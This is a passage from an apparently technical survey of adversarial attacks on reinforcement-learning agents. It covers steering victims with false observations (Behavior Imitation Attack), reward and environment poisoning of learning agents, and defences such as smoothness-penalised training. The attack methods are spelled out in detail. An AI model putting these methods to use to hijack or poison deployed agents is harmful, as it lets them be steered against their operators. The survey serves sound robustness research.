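Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a memoryless victim even a fixed fraction of the best return unless P = NP. For a victim that remembers all its readings over a finite run, the same is true unless P = PSPACE, which would be even more surprising. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) proves that finding the best policy is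 also NP-hard for a memoryless victim that can choose its actions at random.

These results are about the worst case. As Lusena and colleagues point out, a fast algorithm may still find good policies for many particular problems. Training against learned attackers can therefore produce a robust victim, but it can't guarantee one for every problem.

Defence becomes tractable if the victim always sees the true state. The attacker can still change the state itself, the actions and the rewards, but both sides see everything relevant and take turns. If the attacker's only goal is to lower the victim's return, and there are finitely many possible rewards, the victim can compute its best policy in polynomial time.

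When the run has a fixed length, the victim can find its policy by working backwards from the last step. For each action in each state, it calculates the attacker's best response and what would follow, then picks the action with the best outcome for itself. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the attacker sees the action before responding. In the grid, this policy took the victim between the two unmonitored areas without entering either, and the victim kept its full return of 3.

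### Why threats make defence harder

McMahan and colleagues state that working backwards also gives the best defence against attackers with other goals. This is not true in general, because working backwards does not account for the value of a threat.

Suppose an attacker can divert the delivery robot into a side room, where the robot can either hand over the parcel or destroy it.

| Outcome | Robot | Attacker |
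|---|---|---|
| The attacker leaves the robot alone | 10 | 0 |
| Diverted, hands over the parcel | −5 | 5 |
| Diverted, destroys the parcel | −6 | −1 |

Once in the room, the robot would hand over the parcel, since −5 is better than −6. The attacker would anticipate this and divert the robot. But if the robot commits in advance to destroying the parcel, the attacker has nothing to gain and leaves the robot alone, and the robot gets 10. This threat is useless against a purely adversarial attacker, because such an attacker gains more when the robot loses more.

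Choosing the best threats can be NP-hard, even in a short game where the players take turns and hide nothing from each other. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) shows this with a game in which each threat forces the follower into a choice that benefits the leader but lowers the follower's payoff. If the total loss is too high, the follower refuses to play. The leader has to find the most valuable set of threats within that limit, which is the knapsack problem. The polynomial-time method is therefore only reliable against an attacker whose sole aim is to lower the victim's return.

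### Victims trained to withstand changed actions

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) studies two ways for an attacker to interfere with an action. In the first, the attacker's action replaces the victim's with probability α at each step, like someone occasionally shoving a robot. In the second, the robot always carries out the mixture (1 − α)a + αb of the victim's action a and the attacker's action b, which resembles a constant force such as extra weight.

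Under occasional takeovers, the victim always has a deterministic best policy, because only the victim or the attacker acts at each step and neither gains by being unpredictable. When their actions are mixed, the victim may need to randomise. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, α is 0.5, and the reward is the square of the mixed action. If the victim always plays 1, the attacker plays −1 and the reward is 0. If the victim plays 1 or −1 with equal probability and the attacker can't see which, the average reward is at least 0.25. An attacker that sees each action first, like the one in the meta-MDP, can always cancel it and keep the reward at 0.

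Tessler and colleagues trained victims together with attackers of both kinds. On most of their simulated robot tasks, these victims did better than ordinary ones, even without interference. The tests used random actions and changes in body weight, so the results don't show how the victims would do against an attacker trained to exploit them.

Lee and colleagues had more success further training an already trained victim against a frozen attacker than training a victim and an attacker together from scratch. This further training roughly halved the attack's success rate but made the victim somewhat worse at reaching its goal when not under attack.

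Nie and colleagues leave out the attacker's policy. They train a network, Q_adv, to predict the victim's return on the assumption that every later action will suffer the worst permitted perturbation:

Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[min Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)]

The average E is over the next state s′, and the minimum is over the permitted perturbations δ. The victim then learns to do well on both this prediction and the ordinary one. The table compares this method with those of Tessler and colleagues and with ordinary training using TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the return under the strongest attack tested.

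| Robot | TD3 | Tessler and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |

The new method had the highest returns throughout, but its advantage under attack was large only on Ant. It is also slower, taking 5.4 hours on Walker2d compared with 1.9 for ordinary TD3. The older methods look much worse here than in their original tests, which used a different learning algorithm and milder interference.

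The strongest attack in these tests picks the perturbation that minimises the output of a Q_adv network trained for that victim. Nie and colleagues describe how to train an attacker with reinforcement learning but do not report testing the victims against one, so the victims' worst-case performance may be lower than these tests show.

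## Steering a victim to imitate a chosen behaviour

So far, the attacker has had a score for what the victim does, but some behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to score. Yamabe and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a self-driving car to slow down at a particular crossing and cause a traffic jam. A reward function for this would have to assign a value to each speed and position. It may be easier to drive through the crossing a few times in the desired way and record the result. The car's own reward is little help to the attacker, since slowing down at one crossing barely reduces it.

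The *Behavior Imitation Attack* (BIA) of Yamabe and colleagues trains an attacker from such demonstrations. The attacker shows the victim false observations to make it act like the target policy, π_tgt, which produced the demonstrations.

### Earlier steering attacks

The first steering attacks aimed only to bring the victim to a target state. At each step, the luring attack in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* perturbs the image so that the victim takes the next action in the attacker's plan. The experiments used randomly generated target states to avoid bias from picking them by hand, and counted an attack as successful if the final screen was close enough to the target. The attack was less effective in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where several enemies move at random and video prediction was less accurate.

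Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) trained a network to produce the perturbations. McMahan and colleagues note that this lets the attacker pursue objectives other than damage. The network's reward was a hand-designed score for the attacker's goal.

CopyCAT, an attack by Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2020), controls every action the victim takes, not only its destination. Before the attack, it computes one perturbation for each action that makes the victim take that action in any state. It then adds the perturbation for the action the target policy would take. Yamabe and colleagues point out that this preparation can require a lot of computation if the victim has many actions or continuous ones.

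RAT, a later attack by Bai and colleagues, uses people's preferences between recorded stretches of behaviour to learn what the attacker wants. According to Yamabe and colleagues, it usually needs thousands of labelled recordings and runs three separate optimisation procedures. All these attacks also require white-box access to the victim.

### Comparing whole runs

An attacker could take the myopic approach and choose, in each state, the reading that brings the victim's next action closest to the target policy's. If no permitted reading produces the right action, the victim may drift into states that the target policy would never have reached, where the demonstrations are a poor guide. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe how small errors compound in the same way over a run when a program learns to copy an expert's action in each state.

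The alternative is to compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is

ρ_π(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where P is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. For any score that depends on the state and the action, the expected return is the sum of ρ_π(s, a) times the score. If two policies have the same occupancy measure, they act alike in every state they reach.

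The victim under attack follows the composite policy

π∘ν(a | s) = Σ ν(ŝ | s) π(a | ŝ)

where the sum is over the false states ŝ. The attacker wants to minimise a *divergence* D(π∘ν, π_tgt), a measure of how far apart the two occupancy measures are. Standard imitation algorithms can't do this directly. They adjust the parameters of the policy that imitates, and here half of that policy belongs to a victim whose parameters the attacker can neither see nor change.

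### A contest with a discriminator

The attacker can't calculate the target's occupancy measure either, because a few recordings don't cover most states. Ho and Ermon point out that a policy that matched the recordings exactly would have to avoid everything they don't contain. Their method, GAIL, instead uses a discriminator, like the one Bui and colleagues use to imitate a victim.

In BIA, the discriminator d takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1. It should be high for the attacked victim and low for the demonstrations. Its best possible performance defines the divergence:

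D(π∘ν, π_tgt) = max { E_π∘ν[log d(s, a)] + E_tgt[log(1 − d(s, a))] }

The maximum is over all discriminators, and each E is an expected discounted sum over a run. The more alike the two behaviours are, the lower the maximum. For a given attacker, the best discriminator is

d*(s, a) = ρ_π∘ν(s, a) / (ρ_π∘ν(s, a) + ρ_tgt(s, a))

For example, if the attacked victim takes an action in a given state three times as often as the target policy does, d* is 0.75 for that state-action pair.

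Only the first term depends on the attacker, which wants to make it small. Its goal function is therefore

R̄(s, a) = −log d(s, a)

The attacker's goal function is high when the victim does something typical of the target, where d is close to 0, and almost zero when the victim does something the target never does, where d is close to 1. The formula for R̂ from the section on false observations turns this goal function into a transferred reward.

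Theorem 5.1 of Yamabe and colleagues states that an attacker minimises the divergence exactly when it maximises the transferred reward for the optimal discriminator d*. The theorem also covers imitation methods that replace the two logarithms with other concave functions.

### The training loop

The attack repeats four steps:

1. The attacker sees the true state s and outputs a false state. If this is outside B(s), the program moves it back inside.
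2. The victim acts on the false state, the environment moves to s′, and the attacker records what happened.
3. After a batch of such steps, the discriminator's parameters change a little to increase the expression inside the braces above.
4. The attacker's policy then changes a little, through ordinary reinforcement learning with −log d(s, a) as the reward.

As in the earlier attacks, the attacker uses the score for the action it observed instead of calculating the average R̂.

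The third step of the printed algorithm has a sign error. It subtracts the demonstrations' term instead of adding it, which would push d towards 1 for the demonstrations as well. Some papers, such as *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018), swap the labels so that d is high for the expert, but they still add the two terms.

### Attacking without seeing the victim's actions

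This version of the attack requires black-box access because the discriminator needs the victim's action as input. If the discriminator takes s and s′ instead, the score depends only on the transition, so no-box access is enough. The demonstrations can then also consist of states alone.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) introduced this kind of discriminator for ordinary imitation. The discriminator compares how often each transition from s to s′ occurs under the two policies. The paper's main theoretical result concerns only these frequencies and does not show that the imitator chooses the same actions as the expert. If two actions always lead to the same next state, the attacker can't tell which one the victim took. That is harmless if the attacker cares only about where the victim goes. It could matter more in an environment with a lot of randomness, where a pair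 of states gives less information about the action that connected them.

### Why one fixed reward is not enough

Theorem 5.1 is not true in general, because it treats the optimal discriminator as fixed, but that discriminator depends on the attacker.

Suppose a victim chooses between left and right at every step, and nothing else changes. The attacker can show it reading A, after which it goes left with probability 0.8, or reading B, after which that probability is 0.2. The target policy goes left half the time, so the attacker can match it perfectly by showing A and B equally often. The table gives the optimal discriminator for three attackers and the resulting reward.

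| Attacker | Victim goes left | d*(left) | d*(right) | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows A | 80% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 1.25 |
| Shows A and B equally often | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always shows B | 20% | 0.29 | 0.62 | 1.25 | 0.49 |

The discriminator for the perfect attacker gives both actions the same reward. Every attacker then has the same return, so all of them maximise it, but only one minimises the divergence. The discriminators for the other two attackers don't lead to the perfect attacker either. The one in the first row gives a higher reward for going right, so the best response is to always show B, which overshoots the target. The reward then changes to the one in the last row, and the best response is to always show A again.

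No other fixed reward would solve the problem. The return is an average of the rewards for left and right, weighted by how often the victim goes each way. It is highest at one end of the range or equal everywhere, so a mixture in the middle can never be the unique optimum. As we saw earlier, some deterministic attacker is always among the best under a fixed reward, but the only perfect attacker here chooses its readings at random.

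The theorem's equality holds in some cases. If the target policy went left 90% of the time, the attacker couldn't make the victim match it, and would get closest by always showing A. The discriminator for that attacker gives a reward of 0.75 for left and 0.41 for right, so always showing A is also the only way to maximise the return. The equality can also hold for a deterministic target that the attacker can make the victim match. Once the victim matches it, d* can have any value for actions that neither of them takes. A value of 1 gives those actions the lowest possible reward, but the definition of d* doesn't require that value.

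### Repairing the theorem

A weaker statement is true, and it relies on the set of occupancy measures that an attacker can induce in a fixed victim. This set is convex, so it contains every mixture of any two of its measures.

To see why, take two attackers, ν₁ and ν₂, whose victims have occupancy measures ρ₁ and ρ₂. Suppose a third attacker tosses a coin at the start of each run and then follows ν₁ or ν₂ throughout. Its victim's occupancy measure is halfway between ρ₁ and ρ₂. An attacker without a coin can achieve the same result by mixing the two policies separately in each state. In state s, it follows ν₁ with probability

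w(s) = ρ₁(s) / (ρ₁(s) + ρ₂(s))

where ρ₁(s) and ρ₂(s) are the discounted frequencies with which the two victims visit s. Yamabe and colleagues also argue that the set is convex, but they mix the two attackers in the same proportion everywhere. That generally produces a different occupancy measure, because one victim may visit a state far more often than the other. Their conclusion is still correct, since the attacker is free to use a different proportion in each state.

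The expression that defines the divergence is linear in the victim's occupancy measure and concave in d. By the minimax theorem, it has a *saddle point*, a pair of an attacker ν* and a discriminator d* in which neither can do better by changing alone. The attacker ν* minimises the divergence. It also maximises the return for the reward −log d*, because it can't do better against d*. Every attacker that solves the imitation problem is therefore among the best attackers for this same reward. However, an attacker can be among the best for this reward without solving the imitation problem, as the middle row of the table shows.

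Ho and Ermon get a unique solution by adding a bonus for randomness, the policy's *entropy*. They prove that this bonus is a strictly concave function of the occupancy measure, so for any fixed reward only one occupancy measure is best. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) also attributes this uniqueness to the entropy term. In the example, even a small bonus would make the 50% mixture the only best response to equal rewards. But the bonus usually makes the imitator slightly more random than its target. Yamabe and colleagues follow Ho and Ermon's proof in an appendix but leave the entropy out, so they show that two occupancy measures are both optimal for the same reward, but not that they are equal.

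Imitation is one of a class of problems called *convex Markov decision processes*, in which the objective is a convex function of the occupancy measure. Exploration is another, where the agent should visit all states as evenly as possible. Such an objective can be expressed as a game between a policy and a changing reward, though in general not as a fixed reward.

The training loop is a game of this kind. It never trains an attacker to the end against one discriminator, so the error in the theorem doesn't invalidate the method, but it does help explain why the method needs careful tuning. Yamabe and colleagues report that the attack becomes significantly weaker if the attacker and the discriminator learn at badly matched speeds. In the example, an attacker that learned much faster than the discriminator would keep jumping between A and B.

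### How much of the attack is new

Yamabe and colleagues say that they are the first to give a complete proof and a concrete reward for this kind of constructed process, but the general result is older. The meta-MDP of McMahan and colleagues already allowed a score for agreeing with a target policy, and their attacker could learn without knowing the victim's policy. Yamabe and colleagues cite this work but classify its attacks as reward-minimising. They acknowledge that their proof for a general goal function is the 2020 proof by Zhang and colleagues with a different score in place of the victim's reward.

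The attacker obtains its score in a new way. In McMahan and colleagues' attack, the attacker receives 1 whenever the victim's action matches the target's, so it needs to know what the target policy would do in every state the victim reaches. A few recordings don't contain that information. A discriminator can generalise from the recordings to similar states, and the version that takes only states as input doesn't need the target's actions. It also takes account of where the victim goes. After one early mistake, a victim could match the target policy's action at every step and still spend the rest of the run in states the target never visits.

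### Making a robot arm do the opposite task

The main experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. At each step, the policy receives 39 numbers as its observation and outputs four to control the arm. Yamabe and colleagues chose five pairs of opposite tasks, such as opening and closing a window. In each pair, the victim had learned one task with PPO, and the attacker tried to make it do the other. Each task has its own complex reward function, so an attack that only minimised the reward for opening a window would not make the arm close it.

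The attacker could change each number in the victim's observations by at most 0.3, after scaling based on the victim's training data. It had 20 demonstrations from a policy fully trained on the attacker's task. The table shows the average reward on the attacker's task over 50 evaluation runs. The attacker in the "trained on reward" column had black-box access and the task's reward function. The one-step attack had white-box access and could query the target policy in any state.

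| Attacker's task | Target policy | Trained on reward | Imitation, black-box | Imitation, no-box | One step at a time | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,543 | 4,505 | 3,962 | 4,036 | 1,666 | 947 |
| Open window | 4,508 | 506 | 566 | 557 | 515 | 322 |
| Close drawer | 4,868 | 4,658 | 4,760 | 4,626 | 2,891 | 1,069 |
| Open drawer | 4,713 | 1,499 | 1,556 | 1,445 | 953 | 841 |
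| Open faucet | 4,544 | 1,448 | 3,031 | 2,718 | 2,541 | 1,372 |
| Pull handle | 4,442 | 3,617 | 4,268 | 4,193 | 2,198 | 1,426 |
| Lock door | 3,845 | 1,937 | 2,043 | 1,906 | 640 | 589 |

Imitation did about as well as training on the true reward. Whether the attacker saw the victim's actions also made little difference. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to Meta-World's deterministic transitions, which mean that the states alone contain enough information.

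The rewards can overstate success because Meta-World also rewards partial progress. When the attacker wanted the faucet open, black-box imitation earned two thirds of the target policy's reward, but the victim completed the task in only 12% of runs. No attack got the victim to open the drawer. Averaged over all ten tasks, the success rate was 58% for both black-box imitation and the attacker trained on the reward, 55% for no-box imitation and 11% for the one-step attack. Sun and colleagues' director and actor, which had white-box access as well as the reward function, succeeded in 39% of runs, although they had been stronger than a directly learned attacker in most of the earlier tests.

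The window-open, drawer-open and door-lock tasks were hard for every attack. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that the target's behaviour in these tasks is too different from the victim's. However well an attacker plans, it can only produce movements that the victim already makes in response to some nearby, permitted false state.

The one-step attack did poorly because the victim's action in many states was still far from the target's even after optimisation, and because the attack ignores what will happen later. In some tasks, even with a perturbation limit of 10, it did worse than imitation did with a limit of 0.3. However, its search takes 30 steps, each one thirtieth of the limit, so it reaches the edge of the perturbation set only if every step goes in the same direction. A search with larger steps might do better.

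Results stayed about the same with four demonstrations instead of 20 but got worse with only one, probably because the starting positions vary. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number, since the attacker also copies the target's faults. On the window-close task, a poor target policy that scored 803 led to an attack that scored 777. A larger perturbation limit generally helped. With small limits, some runs of the easier tasks succeeded completely and others failed completely, which suggests that the starting position determines whether an attack can work.

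Yamabe and colleagues tried several learning rates and kept the attackers that earned the most reward on the attacker's task. This gives the attackers an advantage they wouldn't have in practice, because someone with only demonstrations couldn't calculate that reward. They would have to pick the best attacker another way, for instance by watching the victim.

### Raising the victim's own reward

A behaviour-targeted attack can even increase the victim's reward. In a second set of experiments, the victims were simulated robots that Yamabe and colleagues had deliberately trained to only a moderate level. The attacker aimed to make them run as fast as possible.

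| Robot | No attack | Target policy | Trained on reward | Imitation, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,027 | 4,574 | 4,681 | 4,423 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,178 | 3,688 | 4,023 | 3,602 |
| Hopper | 1,405 | 3,513 | 3,056 | 3,198 |

The attackers trained on the reward made two of the robots faster than the target policy. Imitation training does not encourage an attacker to exceed the target's speed. Yamabe and colleagues add that an attacker trained on the reward can leave a victim alone when it is already running well, whereas an imitator keeps adjusting the victim's movements and may unbalance it.

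### Images

Like other directly learned attackers, this attack is less effective when the victim observes images. Yamabe and colleagues tested it in MiniGrid, where an agent must reach a goal in a small maze. They again held the victim back during training and used the attack to try to improve its performance. When the victim observed its coordinates on an 8 × 8 grid, imitation raised its reward from 0.44 to 0.94, close to the target policy's 0.96. When the victim observed the grid as a colour image and the attacker could change each pixel by up to three brightness levels, imitation raised the reward only from 0.37 to 0.48.

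An attacker trained on the true reward did no better with images, reaching 0.50, so the demonstrations aren't the main problem. The perturbation limit allowed a strong attack, since the director and actor reached 0.92, but the attackers without white-box access couldn't find one. Yamabe and colleagues leave black-box steering from images as an open problem.

### Defending against an unknown target

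Training against a reward-minimising attacker doesn't prepare a victim for this kind of attack. Victims trained by alternating with learned attackers (ATLA) were still easy to steer in most tasks, and sometimes easier to steer than ordinary victims. On the faucet-open task, the strongest attack got a reward of 3,031 against an ordinary victim and 4,383 against an ATLA victim. The defender could train against behaviour-targeted attackers instead, but doesn't know which behaviour the attacker will choose.

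A victim that hardly reacts to small changes in its observations is difficult to steer towards any target. Yamabe and colleagues prove a bound that expresses this. Let Kₜ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, at step t, between the victim's normal action probabilities and its probabilities under attack. The average is over the states the victim reaches without an attack. Let M be the largest score, positive or negative, that the attacker can give to a single step, and let G be the amount by which the attack raises the attacker's average discounted score per step. Then

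G² ≤ 2M² Σₜ γᵗ Kₜ / (1 − γ)

The bound holds for any score, so the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's goal. The theorem is stated for the ordinary return, but the proof uses the average score per step, which is 1 − γ times the return. For the ordinary return, the right-hand side has to be multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)².

The earlier bound, 2δM/(1 − γ)², also applies to an arbitrary score, but it treats all steps alike. The new bound weights a change at step t by γᵗ/(1 − γ), the total discounted weight of that step and everything after it. A wrong action early in the run counts more because it can affect more of the later states. With a discount factor of 0.99, a change at step 100 counts for about 37% as much as one at the start, and a change at step 300 for about 5%.

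The resulting defence, *time-discounted robust training* (TDRT), adds a penalty to PPO:

λ Σₜ γᵗ max KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ π(· | ŝ))

The maximum is over the permitted false states ŝ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the factor γᵗ, this is the smoothness penalty of SA-PPO, which has the same weight at every step. The factor weakens the penalty at later steps, which Yamabe and colleagues expected to leave the victim freer to do its own task well.

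The table compares four kinds of victim on five of the ten tasks. Each cell gives the victim's reward on its own task without an attack, then the highest reward any of six attacks earned on the attacker's task. A good defence has a high first number and a low second one.

| Attacker's task | PPO | ATLA | SA-PPO | TDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,508 / 4,505 | 4,169 / 4,378 | 4,367 / 485 | 4,412 / 482 |
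| Close drawer | 4,714 / 4,760 | 4,543 / 4,858 | 2,156 / 4 | 4,237 / 4,860 |
| Open faucet | 4,754 / 3,031 | 4,742 / 4,383 | 4,380 / 1,763 | 4,630 / 1,942 |
| Press handle | 4,442 / 4,726 | 4,831 / 4,302 | 3,226 / 1,888 | 4,321 / 4,067 |
| Unlock door | 3,845 / 3,421 | 4,561 / 3,277 | 2,017 / 787 | 3,680 / 712 |

Both smoothness penalties protected the victim far better than ATLA in most tasks. Without an attack, TDRT also earned a higher reward than SA-PPO in all ten tasks, by 28.2% on average.

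The drawer-close task is an exception to TDRT's success. The attacker made a victim trained to open drawers close them almost perfectly, and TDRT failed to prevent this at all five penalty strengths that Yamabe and colleagues tried, from 0.03 to 0.5. SA-PPO blocked the attack at strengths of 0.2 and above, but the victim's reward on its own task then fell by about half. Although TDRT gives no protection on this task, its 96.5% gain over SA-PPO here is the largest included in the average. Without this task, the average gain is 20.6%.

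One possible reason for the failure is that the attacker can wait until the penalty has faded. The emphasis on early steps makes sense if the attacker also discounts the future, but an attacker whose goal is only to have the drawer closed at the end does not need to act early. Closing a drawer also seems easy, since random noise alone made an undefended victim do it in 22% of runs.

The handle-press task may be a second exception. The paper's summary gives 1,928 as the highest reward of any attack on TDRT, but its full results list 4,067 for an attacker trained on the reward. Unless 4,067 is a misprint, TDRT did much worse than SA-PPO on this task as well.

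## Victims that are still learning

A victim that is still learning is harder to predict than the frozen victims of the previous sections. But because it adjusts its policy to every reward it receives, an attacker can also influence it with false rewards.

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues construct a process in which the victim is still learning. The victim uses Q-learning, trying a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise taking the action with the highest value in its Q-table for the current state. After each step, the attacker adds a number δ, between −Δ and Δ, to the reward before the victim learns from it. The attacker's goal is to make the table favour the actions of a target policy.

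### The victim's table as part of the state

Suppose the attacker wants the delivery robot to leave the parcel in cell 3. The robot is in that cell, and its table has 4 for moving right, 1 for putting the parcel down and 0 for moving left. It moves right to cell 4, where the highest entry is 6, and the true reward is −1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the update is

Q(3, right) ← 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1 + δ + 0.9 × 6) = 4.2 + 0.5δ

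Without an attack, the entry rises to 4.2. If δ is −8, the entry falls to 0.2, and the robot will prefer to put the parcel down the next time it is in cell 3.

If the entry had been 8 instead of 4, the same step and δ would have left it at 2.2, and the robot would still prefer to move right. An attacker that sees the cells, the action and the reward can distinguish these two situations only if it also sees the table. The old table, the step and δ determine the new table, which gives the probabilities of the robot's next action. That action and the robot's cell give the probabilities of its next cell. Nothing else from the past affects these probabilities, so the process has the Markov property.

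The attacker's state is therefore ξ = (s, a, s′, r, Q), the latest transition together with the whole table. If Q′ is the table after the update, the probability of the next attack state ξ′ = (s′, a′, s″, r′, Q′) is

p̂(ξ′ | ξ, δ) = π_Q′(a′ | s′) p(s″ | s′, a′)

where π_Q′ is the policy that the new table produces. States with any other table have probability zero. When a run ends, a new starting state takes the place of s′. If the learning rate changes over time, the attacker's state must also include the step number.

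### A smoother goal

The attacker's original goal is to minimise the number of steps on which the table does not encode the target policy. The attacker receives a penalty of 1 for each such step. This penalty is hard to learn from because it does not reflect partial progress. An attacker that has taught the victim nine of ten target actions receives the same penalty as one that has taught it none.

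Zhang, Ma and colleagues replace the penalty with a sum over the states the attacker cares about:

L(Q) = Σₛ max{0, best other entry − best target entry + η}

The "best target entry" is the highest entry for an action the attacker wants in state s, and the "best other entry" is the highest for any other action. The margin η is a small positive number that rules out ties. With η = 0.5, the loss in the example is 4 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 before the update. A change of δ = −4 lowers the loss to 1.7, although the original penalty would still be 1. A change of −8 lowers the loss to zero.

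The attacker's reward, −L(Q), measures what the victim has learned, unlike the goal functions in earlier sections, which scored what the victim did. The attacker can see the table, so it doesn't need to average over anything it can't observe.

The new goal is not quite equivalent to the old one. A loss of 10 on one step and a loss of 1 on each of ten steps have the same total, but the original penalty is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

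### How large the false rewards must be

A victim can resist small changes. Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that if the victim keeps exploring and its learning rate falls gradually to zero, every entry eventually stays within Δ/(1 − γ) of its correct value. In cell 3, the correct values are 8 for moving right and −5 for putting the parcel down. The attacker has to close this gap of 13 to reverse their order, so the attack must fail in the long run if Δ is below 0.65. This suggests defending the victim by designing rewards that leave a large gap between the best action and the others.

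They also prove that an attack is always possible if Δ exceeds Δ₃, which is (1 + γ)/2 times the largest such gap, or 12.35 in this case. A smaller Δ is often enough. In the corridor, the target policy is to move right in cells 1 and 2 and put the parcel down in cell 3. The attacker can leave the rewards for those actions unchanged and lower all the others by 6.9. Moving right from cell 3 is then worth −7.9 + 0.9 × 3.1 = −5.11, slightly less than the −5 for putting the parcel down.

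### Attacks that respond to the victim's progress

Such an attack is *non-adaptive*, because the change depends only on the step and not on the table. Its weakness is that the attacker has to wait for the victim to explore. Zhang, Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of cells in which the attacker wants the victim to learn to move right everywhere except in the leftmost cell, where it should keep walking into the wall. A victim that has learned to move right hardly ever reaches that cell. If it explores one step in ten, it moves left only one step in twenty. Starting from the right-hand end, it needs 20 steps on average to get one cell to the left, 420 to get two and about 8,000 to get three.

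An *adaptive* attack can use the table to lead the victim where it wants. The Fast Adaptive Attack, which the researchers designed by hand, begins with the target state farthest from the start. It rewards the victim for going there, teaches it the target action, and then moves on to the next target state. At each step it changes the reward just enough to put the right action first. If it can make changes as large as it needs, the expected number of steps without the target policy is at most

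k|S||A|H / (1 − ε) + |A| / (1 − ε) · (|A| / ε)ᵏ · D

where k is the number of target states, H is the maximum length of a run and D is the longest expected travel time between two states. In a grid world where H grows no faster than the number of states, this bound is polynomial in that number, provided k grows no faster than its logarithm. With two actions and ε = 0.1, each additional target state multiplies the second term by 20.

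The paper proves only an exponential upper bound on the number of steps non-adaptive attacks need, which doesn't establish the abstract's claim that they require exponentially many. The evidence that they are slow comes from tests on the chain with 3 to 12 states, where the number of steps grew roughly exponentially for the best non-adaptive attack and linearly for the adaptive attacks.

The table shows results on a chain of five states, over 100,000 steps.

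| Attack | Limit Δ | Steps without the target policy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive, designed by hand | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack | 1 | 30 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack, improved by reinforcement learning | 1 | 13 |

The table exaggerates the advantage of adapting because the limits differ, but larger limits helped non-adaptive attacks only a little. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones.

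In four tests on chains and a 10 × 10 grid, an attacker trained from scratch with TD3 never taught the victim all the target actions, probably because it seldom came across the less visited target states. It did much better when it learned only a correction to add to the hand-designed Fast Adaptive Attack. For one target policy in the grid, this cut the time needed from about 1,000 steps to about 500.

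### What the attacker has to know

The attacker's state includes everything the victim uses to learn, so it can become large. The corridor robot's table has 15 entries, and a table for a 10 × 10 grid with four actions has 400. For a deep Q-network, the state includes all the network's weights and the replay buffer, a store of past transitions that the network learns from. When Zhang, Ma and colleagues attacked such a network in CartPole, they froze every layer except the last to keep the state manageable. Their attacker lowered the victim's return much faster than a simple attack that subtracted 1.1 from every reward.

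The attacker also has to practise on whole training runs, and in these experiments it used 5,000 of them, each 1,000 steps long. A real victim may train only once, so the attacker needs a simulated victim that learns in the same way. It must also be able to read the real victim's table during the attack.

Other attackers estimate what they can't see. In *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the attacker's state is the victim's policy parameters. At regular intervals, the attacker slightly changes how the environment responds to actions. It tries to minimize a combination of the size of these changes and the difference between the victim's policy and the target. If the victim's learning algorithm is unknown, the attacker practises on a substitute.

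*Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) replaces the parameters with a short list of numbers that a network computes from the victim's recorded states and actions. The attacker's penalty depends on how far this list is from the one for the desired behaviour. In a grid world, this attack did about as well as one with white-box access. However, the list may leave out something that affects what the victim learns next, so the Markov property may hold only approximately. As in the original construction, both attacks train an attacker with reinforcement learning on a score derived from the victim.

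Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker with even less access in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*. It could only add messages to the victim's observations, and could not hide any part of them or see the victim's actions or parameters. It could still harm or help the victim's learning, or shape that learning so that later messages controlled the victim.

### Choosing the false rewards in advance

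The attacker doesn't have to follow the victim's progress if any competent learner would end up with the target policy. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, look for the smallest change to the environment that makes the target policy better than every other policy by a chosen margin. Their attacker must know the environment but not the victim's learning algorithm.

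Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough to compare the target policy with the policies that differ from it in a single state. With five states and three actions, that means ten comparisons instead of 242. Finding false rewards then becomes a convex problem that always has a solution and that standard software can solve quickly. Finding false transition probabilities is harder and sometimes impossible. For instance, if every action in every state earns the same reward, no change to the transitions can make one policy better than another. On a problem with 100 states, finding false rewards took 0.8 seconds, compared with 157 seconds for false transitions.

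If the victim learns during the attack, the attacker also has to consider the total amount by which it changes the rewards. Changing the reward for a target action would add to this total every time the victim took that action, so Rakhsha and colleagues penalise only the other actions, as in the corridor attack with a limit of 6.9. The average change per step approaches zero as the victim takes fewer non-target actions. *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly assumes that an efficient learner mostly takes optimal or near-optimal actions.

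Rakhsha and colleagues compute their attack by solving an optimisation problem once, and the attack then takes effect as the victim learns. No attacker learns by trial and error, so no reward is transferred.

### When poisoning is possible

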